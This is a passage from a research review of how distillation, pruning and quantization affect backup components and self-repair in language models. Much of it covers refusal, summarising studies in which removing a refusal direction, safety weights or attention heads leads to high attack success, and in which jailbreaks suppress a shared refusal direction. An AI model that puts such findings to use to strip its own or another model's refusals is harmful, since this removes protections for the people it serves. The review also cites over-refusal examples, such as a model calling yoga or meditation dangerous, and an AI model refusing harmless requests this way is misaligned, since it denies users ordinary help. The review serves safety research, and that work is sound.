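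The score does track some real differences. Haskins and Adams found that it fell when they added noise to the student's activations, and that the three pairs kept the same order under eight variants of the formula. They recommend reporting the mean ablation loss alongside the score. But neither number can reliably detect a lost backup, because both rely on ablating one component at a time. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component under such a test, so a student could lose the backup without any change in the student's score.

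### Looking for the known backups

GPT-2's IOI circuit is the obvious place to look for backups lost in distillation, since Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backup components there. But DistilGPT2 cannot do the IOI task. Haskins and Adams measured its average logit difference at −0.29, compared with 3.26 for GPT-2. They found a rough counterpart to one of GPT-2's name mover heads, but it attended much less to the correct name.

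Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) confirmed the failure in *What Survives Distillation?*. GPT-2 chose the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts and DistilGPT2 in 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that DistilGPT2 may simply favour the name that appears twice. None of the DistilGPT2 heads they matched to GPT-2's name movers attended selectively to the right name. If the main mechanism is missing, a backup has no working behaviour to preserve, so this task cannot show whether distillation removes backups in particular.

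Faumi and Sumanathilaka also list all the backup name movers as absent from DistilGPT2, because the backups are in GPT-2's later layers and DistilGPT2 has only six. But its developers initialized DistilGPT2 from every other layer of GPT-2, and its final layer resembles GPT-2's final layer much more than GPT-2's sixth. A head in a later layer of GPT-2 could therefore have a counterpart in DistilGPT2 under a different layer number.

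Another circuit also survived distillation. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 gave such numbers a total probability of 85.5%, and DistilGPT2 gave them 75.0%. One head in DistilGPT2's fifth layer had nearly the same attention pattern as a head in GPT-2's tenth, with an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams had matched the same two heads and identified them as computing the next number. Distillation preserved a main component across two tasks, but neither study tested what happens to its possible backups.

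### The missing controls

Even if students had clearly lost backup components, distillation might not be the cause, because small models may have fewer of them whatever the training method. The best control for DistilGPT2 would be a six-layer model of the same width, trained on the same text without a teacher. If that model were as fragile as DistilGPT2, size would be the likely explanation. Haskins and Adams did not include such a model.

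Evidence from undistilled models suggests size may affect how well a model withstands damage. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, added noise to the first layer of models that had memorized passages of text. The more capable OLMo models withstood the noise better, but they differ in training as well as size. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of ambiguous words, found that ablating selected attention heads hurt a Pythia model with 14 million parameters more than one with 410 million.

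However, greater damage does not necessarily mean less self-repair. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-410M recovered all of a 0.5-logit loss, while Pythia-12B recovered only about a quarter of a loss of the same size. The students may therefore be fragile partly because they are small, even if they can repair themselves.

Researchers could approximate the missing control with public models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, with TinyLlama-1.1B, a model of similar size and the same architecture that was trained without a teacher. It found no measurable trace of distillation in how the two models represent truth. This finding isn't about backups, and the models also differ in their training data, but researchers could use the same pair to compare self-repair.

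The effects of distillation are also hard to separate from those of pruning. Minitron's developers removed half of Llama's layers, choosing them to minimize the loss of accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test. They then distilled the teacher into the remaining layers, using 94 billion tokens. Distillation may even have restored some backups that pruning had removed. DistilGPT2 has a similar problem, because its developers also started from a subset of the teacher's layers. A better experiment would measure self-repair in the pruned model before any retraining, after distillation, and after the same amount of ordinary training instead.

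### Refusal in distilled models

The evidence on refusal is less direct. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the refusal direction in a student model before and after distillation. The student preserved less of its original direction when distillation used the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's. Attacks also succeeded more often in that condition. Since the comparison is between versions of the same student, the number of components cannot explain the difference. Distillation can apparently alter the main representation of refusal, which could weaken refusal whether or not the model has backups.

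Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer, three of which were distilled. They examined prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. Of two openings with almost the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance over 15 runs. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the one model that was not distilled, the outcome was determined more gradually.

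This could mean distillation makes refusal depend on a single early step. But gpt-oss-20b also had explicit safety training, and no such training is documented for the distilled Llama model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by fine-tuning a full-size Llama on about 800,000 samples from the teacher, without removing any layers or heads, so we can't use it to learn how shrinking a network affects redundancy.

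Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal typically reduced the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. If distillation had concentrated refusal in one easily removed place, we would expect removal to work more reliably and harm reasoning less than in ordinary chat models, but the models' written reasoning may account for the difference.

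*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found a related weakness in distilled reasoning models, which were about as biased as much smaller models and had reorganized attention patterns. The models could have lost backup components, changed their main mechanism, or both. To find out which of these happens to refusal, researchers would have to compare self-repair in a teacher and a smaller student that both still refuse. No published study appears to have done this.

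## Do pruning and quantization damage self-repair?

Compression can make self-repair fail by deleting a backup component, by making it support the wrong answer, or by damaging the main components more than the backup can make up for. Pruning has deleted backups in one version of GPT-2 and made them support the wrong answer in another. In larger models, backups kept working after researchers damaged the main attention heads, but made up for only a small part of the damage.

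None of these experiments compared self-repair in the same model before and after the whole model was compressed, so they show how backups can fail but not how often ordinary compression causes this.

### Separating damage from repair

Gupta and colleagues measured both the damage to a model's main heads and the response of everything else. They used the IOI task and targeted retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. After ablating or quantizing these heads, they split the result into

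$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

- $D$ is the direct loss, which is the fall in the damaged heads' own direct effects on the logit difference.
- $H$ is the harm, which is the fall in the logit difference at the output.
- $R$ is the release of copy suppression, or how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract from the logit difference.
- $B$ is the backup response, the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers.
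- $N$ is the contribution of the final normalization.

Total repair is $D - H$, which is Rushing and Nanda's measure applied to a group of heads. The equation always balances because $N$ is defined as the change not covered by the other terms. $B$ is a net figure, so if one head adds 0.5 and another subtracts 0.4, $B$ is only 0.1.

Ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, caused 0.97 logits of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 came from the copy-suppression heads subtracting less, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from normalization.

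Self-repair after quantization can be measured the same way. When Gupta and colleagues quantized ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network restored the other 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss. Relative to the intact model's logit difference of 4.31, the direct loss was 39%, while the output fell by 13%.

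The researchers deliberately calibrated this quantization badly, so these figures don't describe a normal 4-bit model. They stretched the range of allowed values threefold on the side of the largest weight. If a head's weights run from −0.7 to 0.8, the 16 allowed values then cover −0.7 to 2.4, and only eight of them fall within the weights' actual range. Quantization can do much less damage with sensible calibration. In Pythia-2.8B, even quantizing 170 retrieval heads did not cause a direct loss of 0.5 logits.

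This experiment also can't show whether quantization damages self-repair, because the components outside the targeted group stayed at full precision, whereas a normal quantizer rounds them too.

### Do larger models repair themselves better?

Among six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, Gupta and colleagues found that the larger ones repaired themselves less well, even though they have more components to spare. They compared the models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits by interpolating between ablations of different sizes. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, so it did slightly better than before the damage. Pythia-12B restored about 0.12, which left a net loss of about 0.38.

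Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference. In the 12B model they subtract only 0.2, or 5%, so there is less suppression to release. Release alone offset about 73% of the direct loss at 410M and little more than 10% at 12B.

The smaller model's advantage therefore partly overstates its spare capacity, because reducing suppression of the right name helps only if other components still promote that name. However, the other attention heads also responded more in the smaller model. In a separate test with direct losses of about 0.8 logits, their net response offset about 80% of the loss that remained after suppression was reduced in the 410M model, compared with 9% in the 12B model.

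The backups in the larger models still worked. Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking the heads that responded most and holding their outputs at normal values, so that they could not compensate. In another condition they also held the copy-suppression heads. The table omits Pythia-1.4B, where this intervention changed the direct loss. Negative harm means the model did better than before the damage.

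| Model | Direct loss | Harm with all responses allowed | Harm with backups blocked | Harm with backups and copy-suppression heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-12B, blocking the backups added 0.30 logits of harm, even though the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07. The backups therefore protected the answer, but not enough, possibly because other heads moved in the opposite direction and cancelled some of their effect. The positive response was also spread across more heads at 12B, where 34 heads supplied 90% of it, compared with a single head at 1B.

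Different forms of repair may also substitute for each other. The copy-suppression heads in Pythia-1B contributed almost nothing when no responses were blocked. But blocking them together with the backup raised the harm from −0.13 to 0.82, so they probably take over when the backup cannot respond.

It is less clear why copy suppression weakens with size. In the four smaller models, the running estimate of the answer favours the right name more strongly partway through the network than at the end. The two largest models don't have this overshoot, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that copy suppression develops to correct it. But the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name, so the explanation is tentative.

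The unrepaired share of the direct loss, $H/D$, also rose with model size under better-calibrated 4-bit quantization. It went from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, though not steadily. In OPT, a family of open models from Meta, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

At roughly the same direct loss, Pythia-410M repaired all the damage from ablation but only 45% of the damage from quantization. Perhaps quantization has to alter more heads to cause the same direct loss, and some of those heads would otherwise have served as backups. The direct loss also leaves out any harm the altered heads do through later components.

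These results cover one task with templated sentences, and the quantization was simulated. The researchers also left the copy-suppression heads uncompressed in every test. Since these heads do most of the repair in Pythia-410M, real compression could reduce self-repair considerably even in small models.

Still, a small model does not necessarily have little self-repair. If a distilled student lacks backups, its parameter count does not fully explain why, and its reduced depth or its training may be responsible. The results are also a reason not to assume that a larger model will tolerate a compression method as well as a small one does.

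Architecture may matter more than size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of a model's performance. On the same factual questions, it took ablating 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B and one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size. Groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share some internal parts, so one ablation can disrupt six heads.

That comparison measures total damage rather than self-repair, and the two families also differ in their training. The critical head in Qwen2.5-1.5B is in the first layer, so the model may have an early bottleneck even if its later heads have backups. Venkatesh found a similar contrast on IOI, but that result is less informative because Pythia-1.4B had a logit difference of only 0.41, compared with 4.21 in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

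### Backups deleted by pruning

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 small without retraining them. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random.

Removing the heads with the smallest query weights, which help determine where a head attends, deleted much of the IOI circuit. With 50% of heads removed, the name movers and backup name movers contributed exactly zero, and the model chose the right name in 45.7% of sentences, down from 94.8%.

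This is a common-cause failure, since one pruning rule removed both the main heads and their backups. The rule used only the size of the query weights, and the circuit's main output heads happened to have small ones too. This differs from the worry that pruning will remove backups because they contribute little in the intact model.

Milder pruning, at 30%, had already disabled most of the circuit. The rule removed 10 of the 26 circuit heads, and the name movers kept only 9% of their normal contribution. The backups' combined contribution was close to zero, so they did not compensate. Accuracy was 51.4%, about the same as guessing between the two names.

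Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair can survive zeroing half the attention heads in each Pythia model, using masks that could remove backup heads as well as main ones. When they chose masks to remove as many of the ten main retrieval heads as possible, the remaining components still restored some of the loss on average, though less in larger models. With more typical masks, average repair varied around zero. Those masks also removed fewer main heads and so left less to repair, which makes it hard to tell how much repair capacity the pruning destroyed.

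Faumi and Sumanathilaka found another possible sign of surviving repair in a task where the model must supply a year later than the one in the prompt. Removing 30%, 50% and 70% of heads, chosen by weight size, reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 66.1%, 53.5% and 17.7%. As the output heads failed, replacing one earlier head's activations with those from a corrupted prompt had a larger effect than in the original model. This could be compensation, but it shows only that the pruned model depends more on this head, not that the head restores what was lost.

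### Backups present but misdirected

When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of MLP neurons by weight size, all 26 heads in the IOI circuit remained, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Its average logit difference fell from 2.94 to −2.48, so it now strongly favoured the wrong name.

| Group of heads | Contribution in GPT-2 | Contribution after neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|
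| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| Copy-suppression heads | −2.09 | about +0.48 |

The backup heads ended up at about −120% of their normal contribution. Working backups should have contributed more, because the main heads had stopped supporting the right name. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from an otherwise intact GPT-2, the backups compensated and the logit difference fell only slightly.

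The main heads and their backups probably failed together because they depended on the same corrupted information. One name mover gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the right one, so it could still copy a name but copied the wrong one. Having several heads that could supply a name did not protect the model from this damage elsewhere.

The copy-suppression heads seem to have worked against the error, but far too weakly to restore the right answer. Their contribution changed from negative to positive, which favours the right name, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka count this change as part of the harm. Copy suppression would be expected to have this effect, because the earlier components now usually favoured the wrong name.

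According to the paper's methods section, the researchers removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but the paper attributes the failure to the loss of the largest neurons, which supposedly encode names and positions. If the methods section is right, the proposed explanation is wrong. If the researchers actually removed the largest neurons, they did not use ordinary magnitude pruning, and the result may not apply to models that developers prune in the usual way.

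Alternatively, the damage may have been concentrated in a few layers. The researchers ranked neurons by size across the whole model, whereas they removed random neurons evenly from each layer. A global ranking can remove most of a layer if its weights are small. Layer 1 did change greatly, with the error of a tool trained to reconstruct GPT-2's normal activations rising from 0.44 to 156, but the paper does not report how many neurons each layer lost.

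Other conditions also provide evidence for misdirected backups. Removing 30% of neurons at random changed the backups' contribution to −44% of normal, and removing 30% of heads at random changed it to −60%. Random head removal can delete early heads that supply information to the name movers while leaving some name movers in place.

Heavier pruning weakened the misdirection. With 70% of neurons removed by weight size, the name movers and backups contributed almost nothing in either direction, and accuracy rose to 42.2%. A lightly pruned model can therefore be wrong more consistently than a heavily pruned one. These results come from one small model and 300 test sentences, and retraining might repair or change the effect.

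Pruning can also alter the information that components exchange in models that process images. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for particular properties. The original version of BLIP-VQA, which answers questions about pictures, shared 98% of features with a version that had half its weights pruned, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions of a shared feature was only 0.10. After 4-bit quantization, only 64% of features were shared, but their similarity was 0.69.

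If pruning rotated a direction, a later component that relies on the original direction would receive a weaker signal. This could disable a backup without deleting it. Elluru and colleagues did not test this, and the rotation was smaller in their other main model, LLaVA.

### From imprecise signals to broken components

Quantization leaves every component in place, so any harm to backups must come from changes to their weights and inputs. The damage differs greatly between 4-bit and 2-bit quantization. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this damage in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "The capital of France is".

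At 4 bits, the researchers found what they call signal degradation, in which components still do their usual jobs but less precisely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had answered correctly, yet the right answer usually remained among its top candidates. When they took the original model's activations at the end of the subject's name and inserted them into early layers of the 4-bit model, the probability of the right answer recovered substantially, so the later layers could evidently still use a good signal.

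Many errors could also be fixed without retraining. Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits recovered 68% of the lost facts. Amplifying the output of the layer with the most confident prediction brought this to 75%. So the 4-bit model retained most of what it needed, but its compensation had not been enough to produce these answers correctly.

At 2 bits the components stopped working, which Zhou and colleagues call computation collapse. Attention heads lost their focus, and the most active neurons overlapped with the original model's by only about 10%. The right answer fell to a rank in the thousands. The 2-bit layers immediately corrupted even accurate inputs from earlier high-precision layers. A backup in such a layer would probably work no better than the main component.

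Intact later layers cannot always restore the correct answer either. Quantizing only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42%, even on facts that the 4-bit model still answered correctly. The other 30 layers stayed at full precision, so any backups they contained were intact. Early layers apparently do work that later ones cannot replace, so preserving backups does not help if compression destroys the information they depend on.

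These experiments do not measure self-repair itself, and neither does *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), whose findings are more reassuring. It found no drastic internal changes at 4 or 8 bits, and the number of neurons that stayed near zero on every input hardly changed. To look for redundancy, it also counted pairs of neurons whose activity was highly correlated.

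| Model | Correlated pairs in original | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 | 748,867 (−17%) | 781,583 (−14%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 | 24,124 (+11%) | 23,315 (+8%) |

If rounding steadily destroyed redundancy, the number of pairs should fall in both models and fall further at 4 bits, but neither happened. However, correlation is a poor way to identify backups, because two neurons that always fire together may be passive copies of each other, and a dormant backup need not correlate with the component it replaces.

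Changes in the least important components may also indicate whether compression damages self-repair, since dormant backups would be among them. Elluru and colleagues ranked the components of their vision-language models by importance before and after compression. The 25 most important components stayed largely the same after both quantization and pruning. In BLIP-VQA, the overlap among the 25 least important was 0.16 after quantization and 0.56 after pruning. In LLaVA, it was 0.12 after quantization and 0.44 after pruning.

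Quantization might therefore disturb backups while the main circuit looks intact. But tiny changes can reorder components that have almost no importance, so the low overlap could be mostly noise.

### Damage that perplexity misses

Developers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is an average over many predictions, and it may not reveal internal damage that self-repair compensates for.

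Perplexity ranked two of the pruned GPT-2 models in the wrong order for the IOI task. The model with inverted name movers had a perplexity of 74.6, compared with 140.1 for the model with 30% of its heads removed at random, but it chose the right name less often (17.7% of the time, compared with 36.4%). Both perplexities were far above the original model's 11.5, so a developer could have seen from either one that something was badly wrong.

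*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) provides a clearer example. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each meant to represent one recognizable property. Duan ran the same text through Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding its weights, and calculated how closely each feature's activity correlated between the two versions.

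| Precision | Change in perplexity | Features with correlation above 0.9 | Features with correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. The main test split the text into short blocks, which made the original model's perplexity unusually high. In a second test with longer contexts, perplexity improved at both 7 and 6 bits, so the short blocks alone do not explain the mismatch between perplexity and feature changes.

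Features with weak signals were the most vulnerable. At 6 bits, only 5% of features in the quarter with the lowest peak activation stayed above 0.9, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. If dormant backups rely on weak signals, rounding might distort those signals first. But Duan excluded features active on fewer than one in a thousand tokens, which could include some that only a backup uses.

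Pruning and quantization affected many of the same features. When Duan pruned Gemma-2-2B to a perplexity similar to that of the 6-bit version, 79% of the features that fell below 0.9 under either method did so under both. A developer who combines the methods might therefore degrade the same features twice. However, the study used simple simulated rounding and did not test whether the changed features altered the model's behaviour.

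*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning heads that seemed redundant on a language-modelling benchmark made three models reproduce 44–94% less memorized text, while their performance on that benchmark held steady or improved. The pruned heads helped the models recall memorized passages, even though they were redundant for predicting ordinary text.

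## How redundant is refusal in ordinary models?

Compression can only remove redundancy in refusal that a model already has. Most of the evidence suggests that an ordinary chat model's refusals depend heavily on one shared signal, and most of them stop without it. But many components contribute to this signal, and a model can sometimes lose several of them and still refuse.

### From one direction to many

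*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. If refusal had a fully independent backup, it should have survived the direction's removal.

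In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three models of about 7 billion parameters before and after safety training. They copied the activity of 20,000 MLP neurons, 3–6% of the total, from the safety-trained version into the earlier one. This gave the earlier version over 90% of the trained version's safety performance, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no effect.

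The experiment shows that these neurons are enough to make a model safer, but not that a safe model would become unsafe without them. The training method could only rescale MLP neurons, so any improvement had to come from them. Attention heads may matter more in ordinary chat models.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that about 3% of the weights in two Llama-2 chat models mattered for safety but not much for other tasks. Removing these weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the models kept most of their general ability. The researchers counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the figure may include some useless replies.

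Coalson and Hong ran a similar test on four ordinary chat models. In three of them, the attack success rate reached at least 85% while accuracy on general tasks fell by less than 8%. In the fourth, Llama3-8B, the attack success rate reached 88% and accuracy fell by 13%.

These results show that safety is concentrated in a small share of the weights, but that share could still contain backups. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million weights, which is enough for many copies of the same mechanism. Wei and colleagues removed all of these weights at once, so they didn't test whether refusal would survive the loss of one copy.

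Later work complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found a cone in every model it tested, meaning a range of directions that each control refusal. These cones had up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) linked different styles of refusal to different directions, but strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused.

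### Several directions but one point of failure

Coalson and Hong tested whether having several refusal directions makes refusal robust. They removed a single direction from each of four models and tested the models on 200 harmful requests, then repeated the test with a second direction, estimated in a different way. The table gives the attack success rates, along with the average for six types of jailbreak prompt used on the intact models.

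| Model | Intact | One direction removed | Second direction removed instead | Average of six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 10.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 40.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 47.5% |

In three of the models, removing either direction was enough to produce harmful answers to most requests. Coalson and Hong therefore consider the redundancy of refusal in ordinary models nominal.

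A model can have several refusal directions that do not back each other up. Suppose a model refuses when its total refusal signal exceeds 10, and three directions each supply 4, for a total of 12. If the model loses any one direction, the total falls to 8 and it complies, so the redundancy is only nominal. If the threshold were 7, the model would still refuse after losing one direction, and the redundancy would be functional.

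Strengthening a direction can't distinguish these two cases, because with either threshold, a large enough signal along any one of the three directions would make the model refuse a harmless request. Each direction could therefore be enough to cause refusal when strengthened, even if the model needs all three when they are at their normal strength.

The redundancy may be partly real in some models. Gemma2-9B still gave no harmful answer to 40% of the requests with one direction removed, and to 56% with the other removed. Some of these replies may be real refusals supported by other pathways, and others may just be poor answers. The attack success rate does not distinguish between the two.

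Removing a direction is also harsher than anything likely to happen to a model in normal use, and how well a model withstands it seems to be a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. Llama3-8B did very badly after losing a direction but resisted most jailbreaks, while Gemma2-9B was the least affected by the removal but the most vulnerable to jailbreaks. The four models have at most 9 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason before answering. Coalson and Hong note that reasoning models may have different refusal mechanisms.

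Arditi and colleagues found a clearer sign that something other than the main direction can support refusal. They removed the direction from several models and tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model without its refusal direction | Attack success with system prompt | Attack success without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
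| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, the Llama-2 models resisted most harmful requests even without the refusal direction. Their system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference in resistance. Llama-2 may have a second, redundant route to refusal that works only when the system prompt is present.

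### Heads, neurons and directions

Studies that disable attention heads have reached opposite conclusions about whether refusal is redundant. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that disabling one head could be enough to undermine refusal. The attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. They disabled heads in two ways, one of which consistently did more damage, so the measured effect of losing a head depends partly on how it is disabled.

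In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that safety depended on a small share of heads in four models. Llama-3-8B, for instance, began to give detailed harmful answers after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. The effects of heavier damage are harder to interpret. After losing 200 heads, a Qwen model answered 46% of requests by apologizing and saying that it was not sure what the user meant, which is harmless but reflects confusion rather than a working backup for refusal.

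By contrast, Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, disabled up to 20 of the attention heads they considered most tied to safety in each of three models. This removed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals. They attribute this result to compensation by the rest of the network, but they did not measure that compensation.

These findings may not conflict, because the researchers used different criteria to identify safety-related heads. Some heads also suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that disabling a small share of heads in reasoning models cut harmful outputs to below 10%. Disabling heads that promote refusal together with heads that suppress it could change refusal rates little, even if no other component compensates.

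The results also depend on whether researchers examine neurons or single weights. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped considerably with those most important for helpfulness, which would make it hard to remove one without harming the other. But Wei and colleagues found single weights that mattered mostly for safety. These findings can both be true because each neuron has thousands of weights, some of which may matter for safety and others for helpfulness.

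A direction is another kind of unit, one that many components can write to. Suppose 20 heads each add 1 to the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 12. The model can lose any seven heads and still refuse, because 13 remain. But removing the direction removes all 20 contributions at once, so the direction is a single point of failure even though the heads are functionally redundant.

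Refusal can therefore have spare capacity that compression could destroy, even if it collapses when the model loses a direction. Neither pruning nor quantization normally removes a whole direction. If pruning deleted five of the 20 heads in the example, the total would fall to 15 and the model would refuse as before. But it could then lose only two more heads and still refuse, instead of the original seven. A test of the pruned model's refusals would not reveal this smaller margin.

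### Dormant refusal features

The most direct evidence that refusal has backups comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, which Duan also used to track features under quantization. Some features that supported refusal were inactive in the intact model and became active only when the researchers suppressed others, much like the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

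Prakash and colleagues tested the effect of these dormant features on 861 harmful requests. When they suppressed both the active and the dormant features, the attack success rate was about 70% in Llama and 33% in Gemma. When they suppressed only the active features, it was 43% and 12%. The dormant features therefore prevented a harmful answer to roughly a quarter of the requests in Llama and a fifth in Gemma. Suppressing the same number of random active features caused almost no harmful answers in either model.

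This is functional redundancy, but only partial, since many attacks still succeeded with the dormant features in place. It is unclear what these features represent. In Llama, about 31% seemed to concern punctuation or programming syntax. When the researchers strengthened the dormant features during harmless conversations, Gemma called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it, but Llama produced no clear refusals. The number of features is also uncertain, because two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can share as little as 30% of their features.

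### Why backups fail together

The common-cause calculation for two safety barriers extends to refusal. Suppose a model has three refusal pathways, any of which is enough to make it refuse, and each fails on 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of requests.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pathway's failures come from a common cause that disables all three. This cause occurs on 1% of requests, and on the rest each pathway fails for separate reasons about 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

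$$P \simeq 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107,$$

or about 1.1%. Refusal fails 11 times as often as it would with independent pathways, even though each pathway is as reliable as before.

Adding more pathways doesn't solve this problem. A fourth would reduce the chance of total failure from 0.1% to 0.01% if the pathways were independent, but only from 1.1% to about 1.0% with the common cause. If half of the failures had a common cause, the chance that three pathways all fail would be about 5%. If all of them had one, it would be 10%, the same as for a single pathway.

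A shared refusal direction can be a common cause of failure because anything that weakens it weakens every pathway that relies on it. Coalson and Hong found that six types of jailbreak, with very different wording, all weakened the same direction, in one case by 83%. They also examined a version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training. One jailbreak weakened this model's refusal direction by 96% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The weakened direction therefore seems to have caused the failure, at least in this model.

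Shared inputs can have the same effect. A pathway needs information that a request is harmful before it can respond, and if several pathways get it from the same earlier components, an error there can make them all fail. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that suppressing features related to harm also affected refusal features downstream. Shared inputs are probably also why the name movers and their backups failed together in pruned GPT-2.

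Prakash and colleagues found that groups of refusal features could also depend on each other. In Llama, suppressing one group switched off 12% of the active features in a second and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. In Gemma, the same test had little effect, but suppressing the second group switched off the first completely. Counting the two groups as separate safeguards would overstate how well either model could withstand damage.

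The calculation above also assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker looks for whatever defeats all the pathways at once, so a shared cause of failure that is rare in ordinary use could account for most successful attacks.

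## Does compression weaken safety behaviour, and is lost redundancy the cause?

Compression often changes safety behaviour, but it does not consistently weaken it. In studies from 2026, some compressed models stopped refusing most harmful requests, others behaved as before, and a few refused more. Lost redundancy could explain some of the failures, but the experiments that come closest to testing causes favour other explanations. No published study appears to have measured self-repair of refusal before and after compression.

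### Refusal after quantization

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks poor. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this shortcut on 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points although the quality score rose or fell by less than 2. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

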